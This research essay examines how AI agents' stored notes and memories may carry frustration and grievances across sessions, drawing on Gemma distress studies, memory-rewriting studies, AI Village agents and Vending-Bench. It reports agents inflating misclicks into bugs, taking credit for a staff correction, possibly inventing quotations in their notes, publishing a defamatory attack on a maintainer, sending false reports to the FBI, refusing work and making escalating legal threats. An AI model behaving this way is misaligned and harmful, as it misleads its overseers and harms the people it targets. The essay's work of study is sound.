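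*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions how much the patterns reveal. It used word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for individual words that ignore context. Averaging these vectors over a story identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing, even though the writer had been forbidden to name the emotion. Detecting an emotion in a story therefore requires little understanding of it. This weakens the evidence from detection but not the evidence from the steering experiments, which changed what Claude did. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) gives the Claude findings partial support, but objects that the patterns alter output without the reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals.

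An agent's notes could set these patterns off again whichever side of the dispute is right. A note full of despair could do so if the patterns track emotions, and a note describing a situation where nothing works and no options remain could do so if they track situations. In the second case, deleting the emotional words from a memory would not help much unless someone also corrected its account of the facts.

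### Newer models

The nine models in *Gemma Needs Help* have all had successors, and the evidence on those is patchier. The study cites two reports on newer models. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions a table-flipping emoticon that the model used when frustrated, and Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 found signs of distress in cases of conflicted reasoning. These are isolated observations, with no figures for how often they occur. Jhaveri and colleagues' test dates from October 2026 but again used Gemma 3, which is popular with researchers because they can download and retrain it.

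Newer models may differ in how they express frustration as well as how often. Among the nine models, the larger ones gave more coherent emotional replies. Gemma sometimes lapsed into gibberish, while Gemini Flash once said it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". An agent could store a refusal like that as a rule more easily than it could store gibberish.

A model's temperament therefore has to be measured again for each version. This is less of a problem for the Village's longest-running grievance, because the agent involved runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested.

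## What changes when a model cannot see its earlier distress

Gemini 2.5 Pro may complain because of its temperament, but rereading its complaints could also make it complain more. A redaction test, which hides the model's earlier words from it, can check for this effect. *Gemma Needs Help* includes a small redaction test on Gemma 27B, along with two related tests. Together they suggest that severe distress mostly appeared when the user kept rejecting Gemma's answers and Gemma could also see its own earlier replies.

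### Three variations on one conversation

In the standard version, the model is given an unsolvable puzzle and the user rejects every answer. In the first variation, the researchers kept the rejections but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "[Previous response omitted]". In the second, they kept the replies but had the user say only things like "Continue" or "Okay". In the third, they kept both but pasted the whole history into a single user message, with "Previously you responded" before each old reply.

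| Version | Mean frustration score | Replies scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | rose from 1.5 to 5.5 | about 80% |
| Earlier replies hidden | rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | about 14% by turn 5 |
| "Continue" instead of rejection | stayed near 1.7 | almost none |
| History pasted into one message | reached 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% by turn 8 |

The scripted user's next line was a rejection whatever the model wrote, which makes the comparison cleaner than it would be in real life. A real person might answer an outburst with sympathy or more abuse, and hiding the outburst from the model would not undo its effect on that person.

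The researchers explain this as a gradual escalation of emotion. In their summary, they suggest that early, milder replies prime the stronger ones that follow.

Pasting the history into one message made almost no difference to how upset Gemma became. Chat models receive text with markers that show who wrote each part, and in the pasted version Gemma's old replies were quoted inside a message marked as someone else's. Its distress built up even though it was not continuing its own side of a conversation. This is the result that bears most directly on notes, because an agent's notes also arrive as text about the past. Moving complaints out of the conversation and into a notes file would therefore not, by itself, protect an agent from them.

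Notes still differ from the pasted history in important ways. Gemma received every failed attempt and rejection, word for word, while it was still working on the same puzzle. An agent's notes are selective, and the problem may be gone by the time the agent reads them.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Hiding the replies cut the proportion of high scores from 80% to 14%, a reduction of about four-fifths. Removing the rejections eliminated nearly all the high scores. The two reductions add up to about 180%, so they are not shares of a single total.

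They add up to so much because the two causes interact. Only three of the four possible combinations have a result:

| | User rejects answers | User says "Continue" |
|---|---|---|
| Replies visible | 80% | about 0% |
| Replies hidden | 14% | not tested |

Suppose the untested combination, visible replies without rejections, would also give about 0%. Then the amount attributed to each cause depends on which is added first. Adding the rejections first produces 14 points, and showing the replies then adds another 66. Showing the replies first adds nothing, and the rejections then add all 80. Averaging the two orders, a standard method that gives what is called the Shapley value, attributes 33 points to the replies and 47 to the rejections. But the average doesn't predict the effect of any actual change. Hiding the replies would help a great deal while the user stayed hostile and hardly at all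 if the user were friendly.

The share also depends on the measure. The mean score rose by 4.0 points in the standard version and by 1.7 with the replies hidden, so hiding them removed about 58% of the increase. This is lower than four-fifths because the mean also includes increases that stay below the cut-off at 5. With the replies hidden, the average ended at 3.4, in the range the judge's instructions illustrate with "this is crazy, i give up". Such a reply is clearly unhappier than the first one but doesn't count as a high score. Rejection alone made Gemma moderately frustrated, while the extreme replies mostly appeared when it could see its earlier replies.

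Four-fifths may also be too high. The 14% is from turn 5, but the study's text doesn't specify which turn the 80% is from. If it is from a later turn, the comparison exaggerates the effect, because scores climb as the conversation goes on. The share would be under half only if the standard version was below 28% at turn 5, which seems unlikely but possible. The means look more reliable because both appear to cover a whole conversation, but they aren't exact either. The two versions are identical at the first turn, when there are no earlier replies to hide, yet their means were 1.5 and 1.7, so differences of a few tenths are probably noise.

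### Distress without rejection

The "Continue" version doesn't show what distressed replies do when nobody is rejecting the model's work. Gemma could see its earlier replies, but they stayed mild without rejection, so it had little distress to reread. A test of this would insert distressed replies and then have the user say only "Continue". This case matters most for stored notes because it resembles an agent reading a bitter memory when nothing is currently going wrong.

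In a follow-up, *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah rewrote the model's first six replies to sound more frustrated and scored the replies that came next. Replies from Gemma 3, the generation in the original study, stayed as frustrated as the inserted ones. Gemma 4's scores dropped sharply right after the inserted replies. On puzzles, they stayed above the model's usual level but below 5. The user apparently kept rejecting answers, so distressed text with a friendly user remains untested.

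The toy model's g, which is how strongly an agent follows its notes, can differ greatly between two generations of one model family. An agent whose developer replaces its model might recover from its old notes within a few replies. But Dhoot and Shah point out that models can sometimes detect that someone has tampered with their replies. Gemma 4 may have discounted the inserted text for that reason, and an agent's real notes would not raise the same suspicion.

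They also found that Gemma 4's private reasoning stayed calm while its visible replies became more frustrated, whereas in Claude Sonnet 4.6 frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide, but if the difference is real, it matters whether a scaffold later shows the agent its old reasoning or its old messages, since the reasoning of an agent like Gemma 4 would be calmer.

Distressed text can still affect a model that is usually calm. *Gemma Needs Help* also took replies that had already scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, and had several models write the rest. None of the models recovered consistently. This is an extreme case, because an unfinished outburst is a much stronger cue than a note from last week, but it suggests that a model can be slow to become upset without being quick to calm down.

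### Distress and failed work disappear together

When the researchers hid Gemma's replies, they hid its wrong equations as well as its apologies, and either could have contributed to the distress. A model that sees six of its own wrong answers has some reason to write that it can't solve the puzzle, even if those answers contain no emotional words.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models tend to make more errors when they can see their earlier ones. For most agents, more errors would mean more bad news, which could indirectly add to distress. This can be ruled out for Gemma because its puzzle had no solution and the user rejected every answer, so extra errors could not produce extra rejections. It remains possible for agents with solvable tasks, although the effect may be weaker in models that reason at length before they answer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*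 (2026), which reviews the finding, reports that a built-in thinking mode removes the effect. Having Gemma 3 write out its steps in the ordinary way did not remove it.

The placeholder might have had an effect of its own, since it is far shorter than the replies it replaced and looks odd when repeated seven times in a conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, a study of task scores. They replaced models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and in a second version repeated the word to match the length of the original reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores improved by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so length made almost no difference. They also reran some conversations unedited, because a failed conversation sometimes succeeds on a second attempt. Neither control is reported for the redaction test on Gemma.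 The rerun matters less there, since the researchers had not picked out conversations that went badly, but a length check would have been useful.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but replacing most individual replies had no effect. If distress behaves like task performance, a few entries in a long memory may cause most of it, and researchers would find them by hiding one entry at a time.

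### An experiment across sessions

Everything described so far happened within single conversations. To test the effect of stored notes, a researcher would let an agent work for several weeks, stop it at the end of a session and save everything, including its files and the state of the software it uses. The researcher would then run the next session many times from that saved point, keeping the task and events the same and changing only the notes.

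| Notes at the start of the session | What a comparison with the intact notes isolates |
|---|---|
| Intact | (the baseline) |
| Deleted | Everything the notes contribute, both facts and tone |
| Rewritten in neutral words, with the facts kept | The tone |
| Swapped for another model's notes on the same events | What this model chose to record, and how it put it |

Suppose the mean frustration score is 6 with the intact notes, 3 with the neutral ones and 2 with none. The notes then add 4 points, 3 from their wording and 1 from the facts they record. If the scores were 6, 6 and 2, the wording would make no difference, and all 4 points would come from the facts as the agent recorded them. If all three scores were 6, the notes would add nothing, and the frustration would have to come from the model, the events or both.

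Deleting the notes is the simplest and crudest change. It also removes the agent's instructions to itself about how to log in, so the agent may fail more often and complain about that. The notes would then look less harmful than they are. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes another problem. A model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent with its original instructions and an empty memory receives exactly the same input as a brand-new agent. Comparing the two would therefore show no difference, whatever effect the notes had earlier.

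Merely having notes can also change a model's behaviour. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often assistants left out information that a user needed. Gemini did so 16% of the time without notes and 27% of the time with notes from an earlier, unremarkable chat. When the earlier chat also contained a personal remark by the user, the rate was about 30%, which was not significantly higher than 27%. Without the unremarkable chat as a comparison, the remark would have seemed to cause the whole increase. The experiment on agents therefore needs a fifth set of notes, equally long, from a few uneventful weeks.

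### Neutral wording and a broken world

Rewriting notes in neutral words can leave a false diagnosis in place. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) has a workable method for neutral wording. A model writes a short description of a fact, and a separate program that recognises 28 categories of emotion has to classify it as neutral. But the program would presumably accept "the platform deletes my work", which is calm and may be false. A careful experimenter would check each diagnosis against the screenshots and test corrected diagnoses separately. *DriftGuard* (2026) shows how to run such a test on a single memory. It restores the agent to a saved point and runs it twice, once with the original memory and once with a version that keeps the harmless facts but removes suspected bad advice.

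Rewritten notes also have to match the actual state of the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents that had just saved a wrong value, edited their histories and let another model take over. Adding a note with the correct value and an acknowledgment of the error raised the share of correct entries among the next few to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. When they instead edited the history to show the agent saving the correct value, the wrong value was still in place but no longer mentioned, and the share fell from 50% to 44%.

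A second experiment varied whether a change to a database had really happened. When it had not, the success rate on the whole task was 28% after a message reporting success and 45% after one reporting failure. When it had, the rates were 49% and 38%. A note that "the upload button works now" would presumably help an agent if the button did work and harm it if the button didn't. So every set of notes should be tested twice, once with the original fault present and once with it repaired. The repaired runs would also supply a case missing from the Gemma tests, where an agent reads distressed text while nothing bad is happening.

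### Borrowed memories

The fullest form of the swap uses two models and gives each of them both sets of notes. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, did something similar with agents that shop, plan trips and search the web, and used this formula for the size of the shift:

share of the shift = (score with borrowed history − own score) / (lender's score − own score)

If a calm model scores 1 with its own notes, Gemini scores 6 with its own, and the calm model scores 3 with Gemini's, the calm model has moved (3 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 40%, of the way to Gemini's score. Choi and colleagues found that models took on the habits in the histories they inherited. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its work less often after inheriting the history of a 4-billion-parameter one, and the small model checked more often after inheriting the large one's. Performance shifted in the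 same direction even when both histories contained the same successes and failures, so the habits probably mattered as well as the outcomes.

Summarising the history weakened this transfer considerably, which is mildly reassuring because notes are a kind of summary. But the large Qwen model wrote all the summaries, even when another model had done the work. Agents in the Village summarise their own sessions, so more of their manner may remain in the summaries.

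In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing swapped notes over a long run. They put fifty agents on three simulated social networks. Each agent had a persona (a fixed description of its character) and a memory that it wrote itself. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one run, then gave ordinary agents either its persona or its memory and measured them on a set of personality tests. Across twenty pairings, either transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent, with memory having a slightly larger effect. In the live simulation, an agent restarted with another's memory and recent conversation behaved like that other agent from its next turn.

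The two shares again add up to more than 100%, but for the opposite reason. Gemma's severe distress mostly required both causes at once, whereas persona and memory overlap, so either alone produces much of the effect. If notes and temperament overlap in this way, deleting a gloomy agent's notes might change little, because its temperament would still produce most of the gloom. This is a guess by analogy. Alisch and colleagues measured personality rather than distress, used a single, extreme donor, and ran all the agents in the swaps on the same model.

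Memory can also steady an agent. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' answers to a personality questionnaire drifted after they had talked to one another. The drift continued when the researchers stopped the memory system from extracting structured facts and kept only conversation excerpts. They suggest that structured memory may act as an anchor, though each scenario had only three runs of each kind.

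No published study appears to have compared how all four versions of an agent's notes affect distress. Such a study should also score the notes the agent writes at the end of the test session, because they are the only measure of how much of the mood it passes on. Its behaviour during the session measures how strongly it follows the notes it was given.

### What the AI Village records could supply

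The AI Village dataset could provide much of the material. AI Digest has released the agents' stored memories, records of about 37,000 computer sessions with screenshots for most actions, and a dated list of changes to the scaffold. A researcher could find the memory an agent had at the start of a session, check its claims against the screenshots and write a neutral version. Agents built on different models often worked towards the same goal on the same day, so the researcher could swap their notes, although each agent had its own computer and ran into different problems.

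The sessions can't be rerun. The scaffold's code is not public, and the release omits the exact prompts, which AI Digest says it may give to vetted researchers separately. No one can restore the websites, the other agents and the human visitors to the state they were in during a 2025 session, either.

A smaller test would avoid most of these problems. The researcher would rebuild the prompt for one moment as closely as possible, insert each version of the notes, and ask the same model many times for its next thought and action. Nothing outside the model has to be restored, because the test ends before the action is carried out. The number of responses needed is modest. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference δ between two averages takes about 16σ²/δ² responses in each group, where σ is the typical spread of the scores. If σ is 2 points on the frustration scale, detecting a difference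 of half a point takes 16 × 4/0.25, or 256 responses per version. The researcher should spread these over many memories, since 256 responses to one memory would reveal little about the others. The test would capture the immediate effect of the notes, but not the slower one, in which a discouraged agent stops trying things that work.

The records may also contain a natural experiment. Some complaints presumably disappear when an agent has to shorten notes that have grown too long. Length triggers these rewrites regardless of the agent's mood, so the sessions just before and after should otherwise be similar. If the notes sustain a grievance, the agent's tone should improve after rewrites that drop the complaint and stay the same after rewrites that keep it. However, the agent decides what to drop, and it may drop a complaint because the problem has already gone away.

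## What gets written down: how a complaint becomes a lasting belief

An agent's choice of what to write in its notes can matter as much as the tone. In the toy model, k was the fraction of a session's tone that reaches the next notes. But a note can also turn a brief event into a lasting claim about the world that can affect later sessions even if the agent words it calmly.

### One failed click, four changes

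In this constructed example, an agent submits twelve web forms in a session. On one form, its click lands just below the "Submit" button and nothing happens, so it clicks again and the form goes through. The other eleven go through on the first attempt. Over the next few sessions, the agent's notes change four times.

| Change | What the notes contain afterwards |
|---|---|
| Selection | "14:20, volunteer form: Submit did not respond. Worked on second click." |
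| Naming | "The Phantom Submit Bug (14:20, volunteer form): button ignores clicks. Worked on second click." |
| Generalisation | "The environment is hostile to my work. Example: the Phantom Submit Bug (14:20, volunteer form; worked on second click)." |
| Loss of evidence | "The environment is hostile to my work. Avoid forms." |

It's reasonable for an agent to record failures and leave out successes, since a list of buttons that worked isn't needed. But without the successes, the agent can't work out later how often a button fails, so one failure in thirteen clicks looks the same as one failure in one.

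Naming an event makes it look like a persistent fault. It also gives the agent a label for its next misclick, so it can record five unrelated slips as the same bug. Programmers name bugs too, but usually after someone has reproduced them.

Generalising a complaint makes it harder to test. A working button counts against a complaint about that button, but it hardly matters to a complaint that the environment is hostile, which any failure anywhere seems to support.

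The last change removes the time, the form and the successful second click, which together pointed to a misclick. An agent in the Village could still search the chat transcript for the incident. But if it complained in the chat at the time, the search may return that complaint, which the agent could mistake for confirmation.

Village agents give names to events and bugs. AI Digest's guest post on the two Geminis, by Kozobarich and fellow observer Ophira Horwitz, describes a polite staff request to stop pasting large blocks of encoded data into the chat, which Gemini 3 Pro recorded as an "ADMINISTRATIVE ALERT". Gemini 2.5 Pro had titles for many bugs.

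Kozobarich and Horwitz also noticed that both Geminis had begun to treat problems as misclicks in the thoughts that the Village displayed, yet kept reporting bugs in their messages and memories. If the displayed thoughts are accurate, the agents had thought of the innocent explanation but left it out of their notes. But the two observers suspect that a smaller model writes the displayed thoughts as a summary, so the talk of misclicks may have come from that model.

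### Lessons without their evidence

Two studies from 2026 examine what happens when agents turn experience into short lessons. Both measure task performance rather than mood, so they can show how notes become wrong but not how notes come to express grievance.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked for cases where memory made an agent fail. Their agents did household chores, Minecraft crafting, customer service and similar tasks, with and without lessons from earlier runs. The researchers selected 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model compared each failure with a successful run, found where the two diverged and looked for a cause.

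In 184 of the failures (52%), the agent had followed an item in its memory. The item was false in 70 of these cases. In the other 114 it was sound, but the agent misread it, applied it where it didn't hold or overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171 failures. It had to rely on the reasoning that the agents wrote down, so some of these labels may be wrong.

One false lesson came from ALFWorld, the household simulation. According to the lesson, a task to look at an object under a desk lamp ends once the object is either beside the lit lamp or in the agent's hand. An agent given this lesson and told to look at a vase switched on the lamp next to it, declared the task done and failed, because it had to be holding the vase. In an earlier run behind the lesson, a pencil had lain beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent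 picked it up. The later agent had the lesson but not the record of that run, so it couldn't check one against the other.

The lesson from the earlier run was wrong even though the run had succeeded. Lee and colleagues explain that each run is marked only as a success or a failure, so the model has to guess which of its many actions made the difference. An agent makes the same kind of guess when it blames a bad day on a hostile platform.

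In two of the test environments, agents with lessons only from failed runs failed 9.3% and 9.4% of the tasks they could normally solve, a higher rate than with lessons from successes or from both. But lessons from failures also raised overall scores more than lessons from successes did, so an agent that never wrote down its failures would lose useful information.

On average, even lessons without evidence did more good than harm. The mean score across eight sets of tasks rose from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with lessons alone. Agents rerun without memory failed 9.7% of the tasks they normally solved. Agents with lessons failed 6.5%, or 4.5% if they could also open the original runs. A note without evidence is often right, but an agent reading it can't tell whether it is.

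### What repeated rewriting does

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep revising their written lessons. The researchers began with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. In each puzzle, the model must work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and write a program that applies it. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write lessons from the correct solutions to these puzzles, then tested it on them again with the lessons in view.

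The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, but it solved only about 53% by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. It learned from the same solutions in both cases, so the drop came from the way it wrote the lessons.

Accuracy would probably fall somewhat from 100% in any rerun, because a model may fail a puzzle it has solved before. But that would not explain the gap between the two ways of writing. The decline also continued from round to round. In ten repeats on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds.

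One cause was overgeneralisation. Zhang and colleagues found that revising a memory can remove the conditions under which a lesson holds. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, they compared memory that built up over fifteen tasks with memory written afresh for each task. By a judge model's count, the accumulated memory gained overgeneral lessons about five times as fast. In a simulated web shop, one entry made the agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and deleting that entry improved results.

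To find out which part of the updating caused the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes and measured the model's accuracy on the puzzles.

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only added entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted entries but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
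| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Agents in the Village normally add entries with the old ones in view. That setup scored 50.0% here, and hiding the old entries while the model wrote new ones gained another 20 points. Banning rewriting gained only 7 points by itself, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. Letting the model see its old notes seems to have done more harm than letting it rewrite them.

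This suggests that a grievance could pass from old notes to new ones in a way the toy model leaves out. In that model, old notes affect new ones only through the agent's tone during the session, but they may also affect how the agent describes the session afterwards. An agent that can see the note "the environment is hostile" could have a good session and still describe it as a narrow escape. A redaction test could check for this by hiding the old notes only while the agent writes the new ones.

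Agents with full control over their memory also got worse. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their notes, and all four improved at first and then declined. Some decline is likely after any peak that researchers pick out afterwards, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ended 10 points below their scores without memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and ended at 68%.

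### A minimum length for rewritten notes

A Village agent that rewrites an overlong memory must produce at least 7,500 characters, or about three pages. According to AI Digest's record of the day the agents spent working on their memories, the scaffold rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempt to cut about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. It had earlier accepted a 6,486-character text from Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the minimum doesn't apply to ordinary additions.

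Such a minimum length could preserve grievances, though this is an inference that no study appears to have tested. An agent that has to fill three pages will probably reuse text it already has, including old complaints. The rule let Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its memory by at most 44%. An agent that had written about little except bugs for weeks might not have enough other material to reach the minimum.

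However, the floor only sets a minimum length, which an agent can reach with any content. Routine project records took the Fine-tuned Leader's rewritten notes well past it. Ordinary additions also protect a complaint better than the floor does, because they remove nothing, while a rewrite gives the agent a chance to drop the complaint.

What agents think they have to keep may matter more than the length. AI Digest has published a stored memory in which the Leader, reasoning before a rewrite, aims to "retain basically all informational content", probably paraphrasing its instructions. An agent with that aim would keep "the environment is hostile" if it regarded the statement as information.

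### An agent that did not recognise its own screen

The Fine-tuned Leader was a version of the model Kimi that Claude Opus 4.7 had trained further to lead the other agents. It had mistaken its own live screen for a colleague's. In its notes from 29 May 2026, it called this "The Mirror Loop Incident" and wrote that it had sent messages to the group chat, in the third person, about the Leader being stuck, "not realizing I WAS that leader".

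The agent wrote this after the confusion was over. The notes record both the mistake about identity and its correction, so a later session would start with the right answer. They are less accurate about the cause, since the "bug" in the environment was a page working as intended. According to the notes, the team had also concluded that the environment was the cause, while it was judging whether this version of the model was fit to use.

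AI Digest's files contain two successive rewrites of these notes, and the account changes between them in several small ways:

- The earlier version names two of the agents that worked out what was happening. The later one credits only "the team".
- The earlier version forbids opening the page in the browser Firefox. The later one forbids it in "any browser".
- The later version drops a piece of advice on how to observe other agents safely.
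- The later version adds two chat messages in quotation marks, such as "Can someone check on the leader?", and explains that the agent was clicking in order to help.

The wider ban is a harmless generalisation, since the page would look the same in any browser. The quotations are more puzzling, because the agent saved the later version more than two hours after the incident, when the original messages had probably left its context window. It may have looked them up, or it may have made up something it would plausibly have said. Anyone with the chat log could check, but in its next session the agent would have only its notes and couldn't tell from them whether the quotations were real.

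Before each rewrite, the agent also noted in its reasoning that the existing memory broke off mid-sentence and that it needed to "complete that thought".

### A correction that became a discovery

In its notes, an agent can also take credit for someone else's correction. In the guest post, Adam Binksmith, the Village's director, tells the agents that their supposed bugs are mostly their own mistakes, and that Gemini models are particularly prone to misreading them as bugs. Gemini 3 Pro responded by asking for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, which didn't reappear. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz in AI Digest's post, the agent then wrote in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself through rigorous testing, and didn't mention Binksmith.

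The agent's version is partly true. The agent did ask for the test, and it is right about the main fact, that the faults were not in the platform. It also dropped a grievance when it wrote this note, so the writing step doesn't always make things worse. But it left out that a member of staff had been right when it was wrong, which would have been a good reason to listen the next time staff corrected it.

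AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a profile that was summarised by a language model and may contain errors, gives a more flattering account. In it, the agent immediately retracts its findings, apologises to the team and writes a "User Guide to a Stable Reality". The two accounts differ on how readily the agent accepted the correction. They could both be right about the rest, since the profile describes what the agent told its colleagues and the guest post describes what it stored, and an agent can apologise in the chat without recording the apology in its notes.

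The profile also includes the opening of Gemini 3 Pro's last memory, from March 2026. This excerpt contains the agent's rank in a competition, the results of a game about saboteurs and the motto "Validate everything", but no complaint about the platform.

### A character file that the agent could edit

Some agents can rewrite the description of their own personality as well as their notes. In February 2026, one of them, called MJ Rathbun, publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent had offered a small speed improvement. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, reports that Shambaugh closed the request and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post as accusing him of "gatekeeping" and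 of deciding that "AI agents aren’t welcome contributors".

The complaint was partly based on fact. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code contribution, and that the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. A grievance can start from an accurate description of an event and a hostile reading of the motive.

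The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that stores an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent reads this file at the start of every session. Both the owner and the agent can edit it, and the default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." The file therefore works much like notes, and an agent could in principle add a grudge to it as part of its personality.

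The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and published the file. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of a later post by Shambaugh, reproduces the file in full. The file includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", as well as an instruction not to be an asshole.

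Nobody has established who wrote the combative lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" entered the file. One line, "Your a scientific programming God!", contains a spelling mistake that suggests a person wrote it, while others read like AI writing. The agent's own statement, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," doesn't settle the question. Without a dated earlier copy to compare, there is no evidence that the file changed before the attack, or that the agent changed it.

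Shambaugh suggested early on that the agent's own edits might have led it to behave this way, but said this was unproven. In the later post, Shambaugh's personal estimates are a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The operator denies ordering the attack post or reading it in advance, and claims only to have told the agent afterwards to "act more professional".

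Even if the agent wrote every line of the file, the case would not show that rereading made a grievance grow. The code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the file doesn't mention Shambaugh or matplotlib. A line such as "Don't stand down" could still make an agent more likely to fight a new rejection. A researcher could test that by giving the agent the same rejection with and without the line, but it isn't clear which model to test, because the operator switched between models from several companies and the only activity logs are the agent's public actions on GitHub.

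## Shopkeeping agents: Vending-Bench and Project Vend

MJ Rathbun was active for less than three days, while agents that run shops operate for weeks or months. Some of the most dramatic breakdowns on record happened in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), where models managed a simulated vending machine. The models are long out of date, but the setup is still useful because the agents saw their stored notes only when they retrieved them.

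### A window that slides

Before each action, the model received the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, which is a little over 20,000 English words. As new text came in, the oldest dropped out, with no reset or consolidation step. To remember something for longer, the agent could use a scratchpad for free text, a store of named entries, or a database that it could search by meaning. It could read, write and delete entries in all three. In Du's notation, the reading operation R returned nothing unless the agent called for it, whereas in the AI Village R returns everything every time.

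The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered stock by email and gave instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human worker and filled the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. Whenever a model wrote text without using a tool, the software sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools."

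### How a late delivery became a case for the FBI

The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong in the same way as most failed runs. A supplier confirmed a delivery date, and Sonnet tried to stock the goods that morning, before they arrived later that day. When the second agent reported an error, Sonnet concluded that the system had failed, whereas a person would have waited or checked again. It also wrongly believed that ten days without a sale would end the business.

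| Message | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 190 | Searched the web for emergency contacts |
| 193 | Sent an "URGENT" email to an executive team that did not exist |
| 245 | Announced that the business was closing |
| 311 | Complained to "All Departments" about a $2 fee charged after the closure |
| 359 | Reported the fee to the FBI as "automated cyber financial crime" |
| 391 | Refused to continue because "The business is dead" |
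| 430 | Declared the business "METAPHYSICALLY IMPOSSIBLE" under the laws of physics |
| 471 | Described its own silence in brackets |
| 1,076 | Sent an empty reply, the last of the run |

The fee was real, but the agent wrongly believed that it could close the business by email. It therefore saw every ordinary charge as another theft.

The final stage is the most informative about the cause. At message 411 the agent counted $24 in stolen fees and $476 remaining. The lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run was also $476. Simulated time passed only when the agent used a tool, so its refusal to work had probably stopped both time and the fees. In the last 665 messages, the only new input was apparently the same reminder to continue, yet the agent's text moved from a criminal complaint to a notice from the universe. With almost no new events, the agent was most likely reacting to what was already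 in its context window, which by then held its own alarmed messages and a growing number of reminders.

In the tests on Gemma, replies stayed mild when the user only told the model to continue, but those conversations contained little distressed text for it to reread. This run contained plenty, but it's only one run, with no redacted copy for comparison. The reminder also contradicted the agent's claim that the business had closed, so it may have worked like a rejection.

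### Despair and legal threats

Gemini 2.0 Flash also misread a delivery, and at message 245 it announced that its business had failed. More than 700 messages later, it was begging for something to do and wrote, "Just save me from this existential dread!" It asked whether it was trapped in a "digital prison". It then began telling a third-person story about itself, in which a listless agent checks its inbox without much hope. About 80 messages later, the agent in the story noticed from the date of a delivery email that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock them. Gemini then restocked the machine and made some sales.

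The model recovered after finding evidence against the false belief behind its despair. No one had cleared its context or edited its bleak text. Telling the story may have helped by getting it to open its inbox, but that's a guess from a single run. Most derailed runs did not recover.

Claude 3.5 Haiku developed a grievance against its supplier. It checked its inventory once, before a delivery came, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. It demanded $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was for the products. The total later reached $54,520.50, by which time Haiku was counting 124 days of losses.

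In Haiku's runs the context window took an average of 32 simulated days to fill, so the original mistake had probably dropped out of it long before day 124. The complaint stayed because Haiku kept restating it. Each day's email was still in the window when Haiku wrote the next one, so a grievance could persist without stored notes. But Haiku also wrote a lot in its scratchpad, and Backlund and Petersson do not report whether it read those entries, so notes may have played some part in this run.

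### A diary that Sonnet never opened

Every day, Sonnet wrote a long summary to the scratchpad, covering sales, stock and whether the day had been good or bad. According to Backlund and Petersson, it never retrieved these summaries. They were comparing Sonnet's five runs with those of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, so they were describing Sonnet's general habit and not the FBI run in particular. If Sonnet didn't retrieve its summaries in that run either, the stored notes contributed nothing to the meltdown.

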